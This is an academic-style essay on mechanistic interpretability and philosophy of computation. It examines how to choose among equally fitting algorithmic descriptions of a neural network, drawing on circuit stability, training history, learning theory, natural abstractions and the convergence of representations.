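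They then repeatedly resampled the example prompts and searched for circuits again, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 with resampled prompts, and newly generated prompts gave 0.79. Changing the search settings could alter the circuit more than changing the data did. In one Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit that had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical circuit.

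This is a serious problem for anyone who reports a single circuit, but it is weak evidence about whether different circuits describe the model equally well. The circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so many of them were bad descriptions. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More data or a better approximation might remove instability, but non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. A search can also be perfectly stable when two circuits are equally good, if it always returns the same one.

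Some researchers now build stability into the search. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing search on many random subsets of the examples and count how often each component appears. A component is in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, out if it is absent from more than that share, and undecided otherwise. If each run drops each example with probability p, then with high confidence the settled decisions survive any

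r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements of examples. With τ at 95% and p at 90%, r is 5. The resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unusual images than ordinary ones, with up to 41% fewer units. A circuit for crocodiles kept units that respond to teeth and left out one that responds to birds. So stability can be a useful sign that a circuit will generalise, even though it doesn't guarantee it.

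In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) feed the same input to an image classifier and a circuit extracted from it. They use a verification program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a continuous region around some known images. Circuits chosen by testing sample images met this standard in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits found with the verification program always met it and were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged 15.8 units instead of 12.6, and the search took ten minutes instead of a third of a second. The regions contain slightly altered versions of known images, so the guarantee covers small changes but not new kinds of image.

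### Agreement on every input

Suppose we could prove agreement everywhere. A toy network from Hadad and colleagues shows what would still be open. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines the values of six parts by XOR:

| Part | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

Equal values cancel under XOR, so the output is always x₂. The circuit that contains only v₁ copies x₂. The circuit that contains v₂ and v₄ computes x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), which also equals x₂. The two circuits share no parts and take different steps, but they give the same output as each other on every possible input.

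Both circuits survive even if we give all the omitted parts the values they would have on some other input, because those values cancel too. To reject the circuits, we have to take the values of different omitted parts from different inputs, which breaks the cancellation. Only interventions can do this, so testing more inputs would not help. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a similar point about scientists who study nature through neural networks. A network can predict a phenomenon perfectly without working the way the phenomenon does, and a description can likewise predict a network perfectly without working the way the network does.

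The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a related problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He considers someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. He then defines a rule called "quus" that gives the same answer as "plus" if both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. All of the person's past answers fit both rules, so Kripke asks what makes it true that they were following plus.

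A new input can rule out quus, because someone who says that 68 + 57 is 125 isn't following it. But a machine has limited memory and can take only finitely many inputs, so we can define another version of quus that departs from plus only for numbers too large for the machine to receive. Plus and this new rule agree on everything the machine could do. One could reply that with more memory the machine would have gone on adding. But there are many ways to enlarge a machine, some of which would make it follow the new rule, and to pick out the right ones we have to assume that plus was the rule all along.

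Mistakes also complicate this view on inputs within the model's normal range. Llama-3.1-8B occasionally gets a two-digit sum wrong. We could say that it adds and sometimes makes mistakes, or that it correctly computes a function that differs from addition on those inputs. On Geiger and colleagues' definition, an algorithm that reproduces the wrong answers is strictly the better match. They suggest that we might still prefer the plain addition algorithm because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them. Neither reason depends on how well the algorithm fits the model's behavior across inputs.

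Looking inside the machine helps somewhat. An algorithm for quus needs a step that checks whether a number is too large. Interchange interventions can't detect this step, because the check gives the same result on every possible input, so each swap replaces a value with itself. Geiger and colleagues' full definition also requires that some state of the machine stand for "too large", and that forcing the machine into that state make it output 5. An ordinary adding circuit may well have no such state under a simple mapping. So a causal test could favour plus over quus even though no possible input distinguishes them, but only by using states that never occur in practice.

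Someone also has to decide which inputs make a fair test. Huang and colleagues changed only what they considered irrelevant to each task, and chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. Brackets nested deeper than 10 may be a fair test of how Friedman's network matches brackets, or they may lie outside the range where it does so. If every input counts, almost any short description will fail on some of them, and the complete list of weights will again do best. If only the tested inputs count, some descriptions will again be tied. A language model can take random characters as input as well as sentences, so the range of possible inputs doesn't settle where to draw the line between these extremes. The training data, the world or our purposes could settle it, but then the choice between tied descriptions would depend partly on one of those.

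### Machinery that never runs

The check for numbers that are too large is a piece of machinery that never affects the answer. Chalmers relies on unrealised possibilities of this kind, because the rock fails to implement an automaton partly on account of what it would do in circumstances that never arise. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that such possibilities make a computational theory of experience inconsistent. The argument uses three claims:

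1. If two systems go through exactly the same physical activity over some period, they have the same experiences during it.
2. For each kind of experience, there is some program and input such that any machine running that program on that input has the experience.
3. A system can have experiences only if it is performing a non-trivial computation.

Maudlin's machine, Olympia, steps through the states of such a program for one particular input. Its mechanism is so simple that it could do nothing else. Maudlin then attaches spare machinery that would take over if the input were different. With this connected, Olympia would respond correctly to any input, so it is running the program and, by the second claim, has the experience. The spare parts never move on the actual input, so disconnecting them doesn't change the activity or, by the first claim, the experience. But what remains is too simple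 to count as a non-trivial computation, so by the third claim there is no experience.

The argument doesn't rely on Olympia being made of odd materials. Maudlin finds it no harder to understand how water in pipes could give rise to a toothache than how neurons could.

The same difficulty arises for neural networks if success on new inputs decides which algorithm they run. On any given input, many units may have an activation of zero and pass nothing on. We could cut their outgoing connections without changing any activation on that run, although the network might then fail on other inputs. If those failures meant that it was running a different algorithm, cutting the connections would have changed what the network computed on that run, even though every activation stayed the same.

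Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes that computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing, so the spare machinery is unnecessary. On this account, a system can implement a program running on some inputs but not on others. Whether Olympia performs the computation on its one input doesn't depend on the spare parts, so disconnecting them can't stop an experience.

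Klein's reply still relies on counterfactuals, since a disposition is a fact about what something would do. It could exclude the rock, whose changes of state depend on accidents in its surroundings. A clock is harder to exclude, because it goes through its states reliably, as Olympia does without the spare parts. Anyone who gives up the demand for correct behaviour on other inputs needs another reason to deny that a clock runs a complicated program.

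If Klein is right, a description that fails on new inputs may still be correct for the old ones. The bracket network might use one algorithm up to a depth of 10 and something else at greater depths. We need evidence that the network handles depths 5 and 12 in the same way before we count a failure at depth 12 against a description of what happens at depth 5.

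## The view that training decides

A trained network has its structure because of how that structure affected the error during training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, runs the network on some examples and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands of times. If two descriptions fit the trained network equally well, perhaps the right one identifies the structure that training built and how that structure lowered the loss.

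This view would deal with several earlier problems. Gradient descent would not have built the inert gender neuron that Sutter, Yao and colleagues added to a language model, because changing the weights that feed it would never alter the loss. An untrained language model has no structure selected by training, so the algorithms that flexible mappings can align with it would not count as algorithms it implements.

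### What a structure is for

The idea comes from a theory of biological function associated with the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. Hearts both pump blood and thump, but they exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has that function. The theory extends to representation, where a state's content depends on how earlier states of that kind guided successful behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the theory to language models by treating a weight configuration's role in reducing the loss as its function.

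Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a version that suits machines better. An outcome is a "task function" of a system if the system produces it robustly, over a range of inputs and conditions, and if natural selection, learning, the system's own survival or a designer's intention explains why it does so.

A hidden unit in a network learning XOR starts with random weights, so its activation carries some accidental information about the inputs. On each example, gradient descent works backwards from the output error to find how changing the unit's activation would have changed the loss. If higher activation when both inputs are 1 would have reduced the loss, the update makes the unit more active in that case. After many updates, the unit has a robust effect on the output, and learning explains why it has that effect, so both of Shea's conditions hold.

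The analogy with evolution is imperfect. Natural selection works on organisms that exist, whereas gradient descent calculates the effects of small changes to a single network. Gradient descent also leaves a weight that never affects the loss at its random starting value, unless training includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all the weights. A structure's presence in a trained network therefore doesn't show that training selected it.

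Still, the theory addresses two problems that the causal tests left open. If training shaped the relevant parts of Llama by rewarding correct sums, its occasional wrong sums count as failures to add. The theory also identifies which effect matters when we look for proportional causes. A language model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next, so training acted on the probabilities and not just on the most likely word.

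An appeal to training can refer to how the weights actually developed, how further training would tend to change them, or how readily the network would learn something else. These can support different descriptions, and each requires different evidence.

### Tasks and content

Shagrir's full example of moving the voltage threshold between 0 and 1 has two gates side by side. With the threshold at 5 volts, one gate computes AND and the other computes XOR. Their outputs, read together as a two-digit binary number, are the sum of the inputs, so the device adds. With the threshold at 2.5 volts, both gates compute OR, so the device no longer adds.

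Shagrir grants that the device implements both structures, but argues that a theory of what it computes should include only the one underlying its task. For example, part of our visual system might work out depth from the difference between the two eyes' images, while a physically identical part of some remote creature's auditory system works out a property of sounds. If different structures underlie the two tasks, Shagrir holds that the two parts perform different computations, and that the content of each part's states determines which computation it performs.

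Other philosophers agree that something outside the device must determine which computation it performs, but deny that content does this. Fresco and colleagues appeal to the device's function in the wider system. Frances Egan holds in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the external facts are ordinary causal facts about how voltages affect behaviour, and that content is only a gloss on them.

For a trained network, the loss can determine how to read the output. If training compares the output with 1 for true and 0 for false, it is clear which outputs should count as true. But the loss contains no target values for hidden units. Méloux and colleagues could read one trained unit as either NAND or NOR, even though they knew exactly what task the network was trained on.

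### Two routes to one skull

If a network's tasks don't determine how to describe its hidden units, perhaps the history of its weights does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every input.

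One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose which to breed, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. The researchers trained the other network, which had an equivalent architecture and random starting weights, to match the skull using gradient descent.

The pictures look identical, but the networks' internal activations are very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the two sides become symmetric only at the output, and changing single weights distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues attribute much of this to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before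 they looked like skulls, whereas gradient descent took a more direct path to the finished image.

This is good evidence that history leaves marks that behaviour doesn't show, but weaker evidence that history determines what the network computes now, because the marks are visible in the activations even to someone who doesn't know the history. Different histories can also leave similar marks. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for being compressible. Gradient descent then produced much more regular activations for a picture of a butterfly. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images, and got a skull network that changed fairly smoothly but had no neat controls for the eyes or mouth. Architecture matters too, as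 *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds orderly solutions within a narrow range of depths and connection densities.

### Pressure on the weights

Another way to appeal to training is to ask whether a small change to the network's current weights would raise the loss, so that further training would push them back. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies this question. Levine (2026) explains it with small examples in *Math for AI safety*. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and its loss is a²b². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so once one weight is zero, the other can change without raising the loss. The settings with a loss below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.22. If the loss were a² + b², which is zero only when both weights are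 zero, they would cover about 0.0003.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly this area or volume shrinks as we demand a lower loss. A lower λ means that more of the nearby settings work almost as well. The theory applies exactly to Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it on the data. If solutions A and B have equal loss, then after n examples

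odds of A over B ∝ n^(λ of B − λ of A),

apart from terms that change more slowly. If λ is 2 for A and 3 for B, ten times as much data makes the odds about ten times more favourable to A.

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) uses this theory to show that a Bayesian learner can prefer one program to another that computes the same function. The paper considers a universal machine, which runs any program by reading its code from a tape, and gives it a small probability of misreading each symbol. Two programs that give the same answers when read correctly may differ in which misreadings would make the answer wrong. Error correction in a program, for instance, lowers the upper bound on its λ. In a program that checks whether a string contains the letter A, 24 of the 30 basic ways to vary the code have no effect on the output to second order.

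However, the preference depends on the machine. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running it, which hides that part's structure. They don't expect any program to have a single correct geometry. The problem resembles that of choosing a description language, and the two are related, since a program's Kolmogorov complexity bounds its learning coefficient, as *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) shows. The problem is less serious for neural networks, because the architecture already determines what the weights are and how the network uses them.

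It is also unclear whether gradient descent shares the Bayesian preference. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect that it does, and Levine lists the question as open. But Wang and Murfet (2026) report some encouraging evidence in *Patterning*. They trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets are correctly nested, and left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each kind.

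Wang and Murfet estimated which examples would raise λ for each solution, added more examples of those types, and trained 100 new networks on each set of data. They tested the networks on the omitted sequences, which the nesting rule rejects and the counting rule accepts:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| With extra "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
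| With extra "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

Both rules classify all the added examples correctly, so the new data changed which algorithm the networks learned without giving either rule an advantage in accuracy. The "almost equal" examples were meant to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for both solutions, and more for nesting, which the theory did not predict. The experiment also compared two rules that disagree on some inputs, so the claim that training can choose between algorithms that agree on all inputs still rests mainly on the Bayesian theory.

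### How quickly a network learns something else

In *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (2024), presented at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, the philosopher John Morrison proposed a definition that does apply to algorithms with the same outputs. On his definition, how quickly a network learns other mappings from inputs to outputs determines which algorithm it implements. For example, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) always give the same answer. To compute 4x + 2, the first formula needs one change, to its multiplier, while the second needs two, because it becomes 4(x + ½). To compute 4x + 4, the first needs two changes and the second needs one. A network that had memorised its four training answers would have to change all four in either case.

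Morrison trained two networks on 2x + 2, with the same architecture but different starting weights, and then retrained them on other mappings. One learned 4x + 4 and 8x + 8 faster, so by this definition it doesn't implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1). The other learned 4x + 2 and 8x + 2 faster, which suggests that it implements 2x + 2 instead. The definition is attractive because nobody has to find the steps inside the network to apply it.

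But learning speed also depends on how a network stores its numbers. Suppose two very small networks both multiply x by a weight of 2 and add a constant of 2. One makes the constant from a fixed input of 1 and a weight of 2, the other from a fixed input of 2 and a weight of 1. If we retrain both weights by plain gradient descent on x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a learning rate of 0.05, the mean squared error falls below 0.1 after this many updates:

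| How the network makes the constant | Learning 4x + 2 | Learning 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input 1, weight 2 | 2 | 29 |
| Fixed input 2, weight 1 | 20 | 2 |

Both networks double x and then add 2, yet under Morrison's definition the second would not implement 2x + 2. Morrison accepts that the algorithm depends on the learning rule and the training data. This is a serious drawback, because a saved model doesn't come with a learning rule, so which algorithm it implements would depend on how someone chose to retrain it.

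Learning tests can still reveal internal structure. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built a network by hand that computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and trained others to fit the same function. They then repeatedly retrained all the networks on positive inputs only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and raising it again. The hand-built network remained much more accurate on negative inputs than the trained ones. It lost this advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which lacks the symmetry of |x|. So the test shows which regularities a network has built in, but only if the new task suits them.

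### A network without a past

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines lightning destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning a nearby dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which he calls Swampman, behaves just as he did but has no history of evolution or learning. Similarly, a random number generator could in principle produce every weight of a trained language model. Any intervention would have the same result in both models. If a model's actual history determines which algorithm it runs, though, the trained model runs a definite algorithm and its duplicate does not.

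Very small cases of this kind exist, such as the untrained networks of Méloux and colleagues that happened to compute a logic gate.

A defender can accept the conclusion. Egan's *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* points out that a physically identical mechanism with no history of selection would lack any feature that depends on such a history, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is not money. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents Shea's theory as a softer response, because it relaxes the demand for an evolutionary past. On this theory, Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but can acquire it as learning and survival begin to explain what Swampman does. These replies are reasonable about what a structure is for, but much less convincing about what a network computes, since the duplicate goes through the same steps and each step has the same causes. Learning coefficients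 and learning speeds avoid the problem, because the duplicate shares them if we use the same data and training method.

Questions about history become practical with software. The easiest case is a copied weight file. The copy has its values because the original had them, and the original got them from training, much as a child's heart inherits its function. But a randomly generated file could happen to contain exactly the same bits, and if someone mixed the two up, no test could show which was which.

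Engineers also merge models by averaging their weights. Suppose we average the hand-made XOR network with a copy whose two hidden units are in the opposite order. Both networks run the same algorithm. In the average, each hidden unit computes A + B − ½, with negative results replaced by zero, and has a weight of −½ to the output. The output is never above zero, so it always counts as false. A merged network can therefore get all its weights from working networks without running their algorithm. If an engineer keeps a merged model because it works, the engineer has selected the whole model, which tells us little about its parts. Direct edits are simpler, at least on Shea's account, because the editor's intention can give the altered weights a function.

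A distilled model learns to reproduce another model's outputs, including its mistakes. Training selected its parts for matching the teacher's outputs, but those parts may work differently from the teacher's. The skull network that Kumar and colleagues trained by gradient descent is an extreme example, because it learned from the bred network's output at every pixel and still developed different internals. Lehman and Stanley passed on some of the teacher's internal organisation by also training new networks to match the distances between the teacher's internal states. On the picture tasks, these networks generally forgot less than ordinary ones but more than the bred ones.

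### One structure, several descriptions

A more basic difficulty is that training can favour one network over another, but non-identifiability concerns several descriptions of a single network. These descriptions all apply to the same weights, so the training history, learning coefficient and learning speeds are the same whichever description is used. When gradient descent updated the unit that can be read as NAND or NOR, the updates depended on its activation, not on which gate it was called.

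A training record also does not come divided into the right parts. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes that theories of selected function explain what states represent within a system that is already organised. We must pick out a state before we can ask what it was selected for, and we can describe the same training run in terms of single units or directions across many units.

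Philosophers of biology have a similar problem with toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things. If these were usually insects in the toads' past, then "insect" and "small dark thing" explain equally well why snapping succeeded. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Jerry Fodor's complaint that selection therefore leaves content indeterminate. Neander and Millikan both give principled replies, but they disagree. Neander looks at what the toad's perceptual system had the function of responding to, which favours "small dark thing". Millikan looks at what the systems that use the perceptual state needed to succeed, which favours something like "food".

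To apply Millikan's approach to a hidden unit, we look at the later layers. We again use the test for proportional causes, checking whether those layers respond to the NAND/NOR unit's intermediate activation as they do to its high one or its low one. The training loss now determines which effects count, and the training data determine the inputs.

The training data can't always single out one description. They contain finitely many sums, and some version of Kripke's "quus" matches "plus" on all of them but differs elsewhere. A structure that lowered the loss by adding therefore also lowered it by "quadding". If we say that training selected the simpler rule, we are using simplicity to choose between them.

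## The view that the world supplies the right variables

A learner that has to predict the physical world may have less freedom to choose its concepts than one that only has to fit a list of sums. Most summaries of the molecules in a container of gas, such as the exact speed of every millionth one, become useless almost at once, but temperature stays useful. We can measure it in any corner, and it captures nearly everything we can learn from the molecules in one corner about those in another. Almost any learner that studied gases would have reason to find it. If so, describing such a learner in terms of temperature isn't arbitrary in the way that the choice of gates was when we counted the length of XOR formulas.

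The researcher John Wentworth calls the general idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, quotes its two parts. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself. The second is that a wide variety of learners will settle on approximately the same low-dimensional summaries, which are the concepts people typically use. Wentworth adds in a set of slides that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work.

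The hypothesis suggests breaking ties between descriptions of a network in favor of the one whose variables are natural abstractions. This resembles the philosopher David Lewis's view that some properties are more natural than others, but natural abstractions have a mathematical definition.

### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

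- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

In practice both conditions hold only approximately, with small errors ε. For example, suppose a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation is exact. We can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from either batch, so redundancy nearly holds, provided that we round the bias, since no batch could determine all its decimal places.

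Coarser rounding makes a latent easier to recover but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained. An extreme version keeps only whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. The majority is therefore almost perfectly redundant, but it is a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one of them. If we know only that heads was more common in the first batch, we can't tell whether it had 510 heads or 950, and the second batch will probably have a similar number.

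Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem links the two conditions. If Λ mediates between the parts and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. Everything that the parts have in common has to pass through Λ, and Λ′ is something they have in common. With errors, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε of mediation + 2 × ε of redundancy.

For the coin this gives 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the bias can nearly always say which side came up more often.

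Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, have different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob might use the whole of X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone, and likewise from X₂ alone. If both learners use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they differ only in their labels.

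The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob are Bayesian learners who give the same probabilities to the observations.
2. They agree on how to divide the observations into parts.
3. Each learner's latents make the parts independent.

Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value whichever part we compute it from, and if the parts are independent once we know that value.

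### What the theorem leaves open

Two years earlier, *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) had reviewed Wentworth's programme and identified several gaps, including that its results concerned infinite limits. A gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance would exclude most of the concepts we care about. The 2025 theorem answers this objection because it applies to two batches of 1,000 flips without taking a limit, and it quantifies the error. It also provides full proofs about minimal latents in place of what Chan and colleagues had described as rudimentary sketches.

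Their objection about the choice of parts is still unanswered. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a point or both to the right of it. Either particle's position is enough to determine the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance alone doesn't determine the side, so the side is not redundant in these coordinates. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners agree on a division into parts, which is reasonable for two batches of flips. For a network's activations, though, the original problem was how to choose between single units and rotated directions.

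Chan and colleagues also object that information theory ignores how a learner stores its information. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, yet nobody can read it without the key. Similarly, the claim that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's puts no limit on how complicated that function may be. Sutter and colleagues showed with lookup tables that a match means little when the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, so a tie-breaker that relies on natural latents still needs a separate limit on the mapping's complexity.

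No one has proved that training makes learners use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that it should tend to. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system that must make its predictions from limited information should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant across the parts, so it should suit a system that has to cope when one input is unreliable. The argument is plausible, but it falls short of the selection theorem that Chan and colleagues said was missing.

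### Shared variables and shared algorithms

Even a complete proof would show only that learners share variables about the world. They could still use those variables differently, and the competing algorithms proposed for a single network usually differ in what the network does with its variables.

For XOR, the world supplies the inputs A and B and perhaps the answer, but none of the steps between them. If A and B are independent coin flips, they share no information, so their natural latent is an uninformative constant. One network can compute OR and AND from these inputs while another computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", and the two may represent A and B in exactly the same way. Choosing between these sets of steps would require the stronger claim that learners converge on algorithms, which researchers can test most directly in small networks trained on arithmetic.

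The weaker claim still has some use. English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender, so requiring variables to come from the world gives us a reason to reject the diagonal coordinate in Sutter and colleagues' parasite feature. The requirement helps only where we already know the relevant variables.

Geiger and colleagues hold that what a mental structure represents depends on which algorithm it implements, because the algorithm helps us divide the system into causally relevant variables. A causally inert neuron may track temperature perfectly, but we would hesitate to say that the network uses temperature as a variable. If they are right, we would have to find the variables and the algorithm together, rather than getting the variables from the world first.

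### Whether models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. For example, if a vision model places two photographs close together, a large language model is more likely than a small one to place their captions close together.

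Later tests have shown that the result depends on how we score similarity. A local score counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. A global score, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Both kinds of score can rise by chance as models grow, especially if researchers compare many pairs of layers and report the best match.

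Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what scores chance would produce. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend in CKA and other global scores then largely disappeared, while the trend in local scores remained. As models got larger, their representations became more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

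However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the correction itself can remove a global trend when it is applied to the best match over many layers, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards. Local agreement seems well supported, but it doesn't establish a common list of variables, since two models can agree on every item's neighbours without sharing a single coordinate.

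*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which bears more closely on algorithms, compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights, so much of the similarity comes from the models' common architecture, which transforms the same inputs in similar ways before any learning. The similarity that remains after training is concentrated in the layers before the model reaches a decision and is strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. The paper concludes that models represent their inputs in similar ways but use different processes to act on those representations.

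This fits the distinction between variables and algorithms, though the evidence is indirect. CKA compares how activations are arranged, and two networks could arrange them differently while running the same algorithm. Chan and colleagues also mention a finding by McCoy, Min and Linzen that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. Two models that give different answers to the same new inputs can't be running the same algorithm on those inputs, however similar their representations look.

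Agreement between models also doesn't settle what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that without some criterion for what a state represents, we risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a representation. Even if two toads respond to all the same things, we still have to choose whether their states represent "insect" or "small dark thing".

### Looking for a network's own variables

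If the world supplies the right variables, a good method for finding a network's variables should keep finding the same ones. Researchers have tested this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed direction in activation space.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the features that sparse autoencoders learn form a "canonical" set, one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information. Others duplicated information the smaller dictionaries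 already had, and worked only as replacements for existing features.

Larger dictionaries also weren't just more complete, because their features could be partly broken down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, and it approximated each direction with about four simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Still, a language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

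Leask and colleagues use the example of coloured shapes to explain why this happens. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The method favours the nine because it favours having few active features. But if colour and shape vary independently in the world, the six describe it better. A believer in natural abstractions can therefore reply that the method selects for the wrong property.

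Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the dictionary's size fixed and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its directions were similar enough. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of them for a small Pythia model, and two of 131,000 features shared 30% for Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, so the fact that a feature is easy to interpret is not evidence that it belongs to the network itself.

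Agreement was higher between dictionaries trained for longer or with an older kind of penalty, and lower between larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should view the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

All these dictionaries describe the same trained network, so their disagreement comes from the method and doesn't show that the network has no variables of its own. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features which reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, but as a group they cover the same small regions of activation space in each run. In such a region, the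 network may have a definite set of dimensions but no privileged coordinates. The stable features are better candidates for variables that the network shares with the world, although they might also reappear because of a bias common to all the runs.

### Levels that predict themselves

Variables might also come from the system's own behaviour over time, without comparing it to other learners. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) starts from how software relates to hardware. When a program runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, and the individual electrons make no further difference. *Emergence* (2025) expresses the same idea in terms of control. Changing the code reliably changes what the hardware does, whatever the electrons are doing.

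Let X be the full state of a system and Z a coarser summary of it. The level Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

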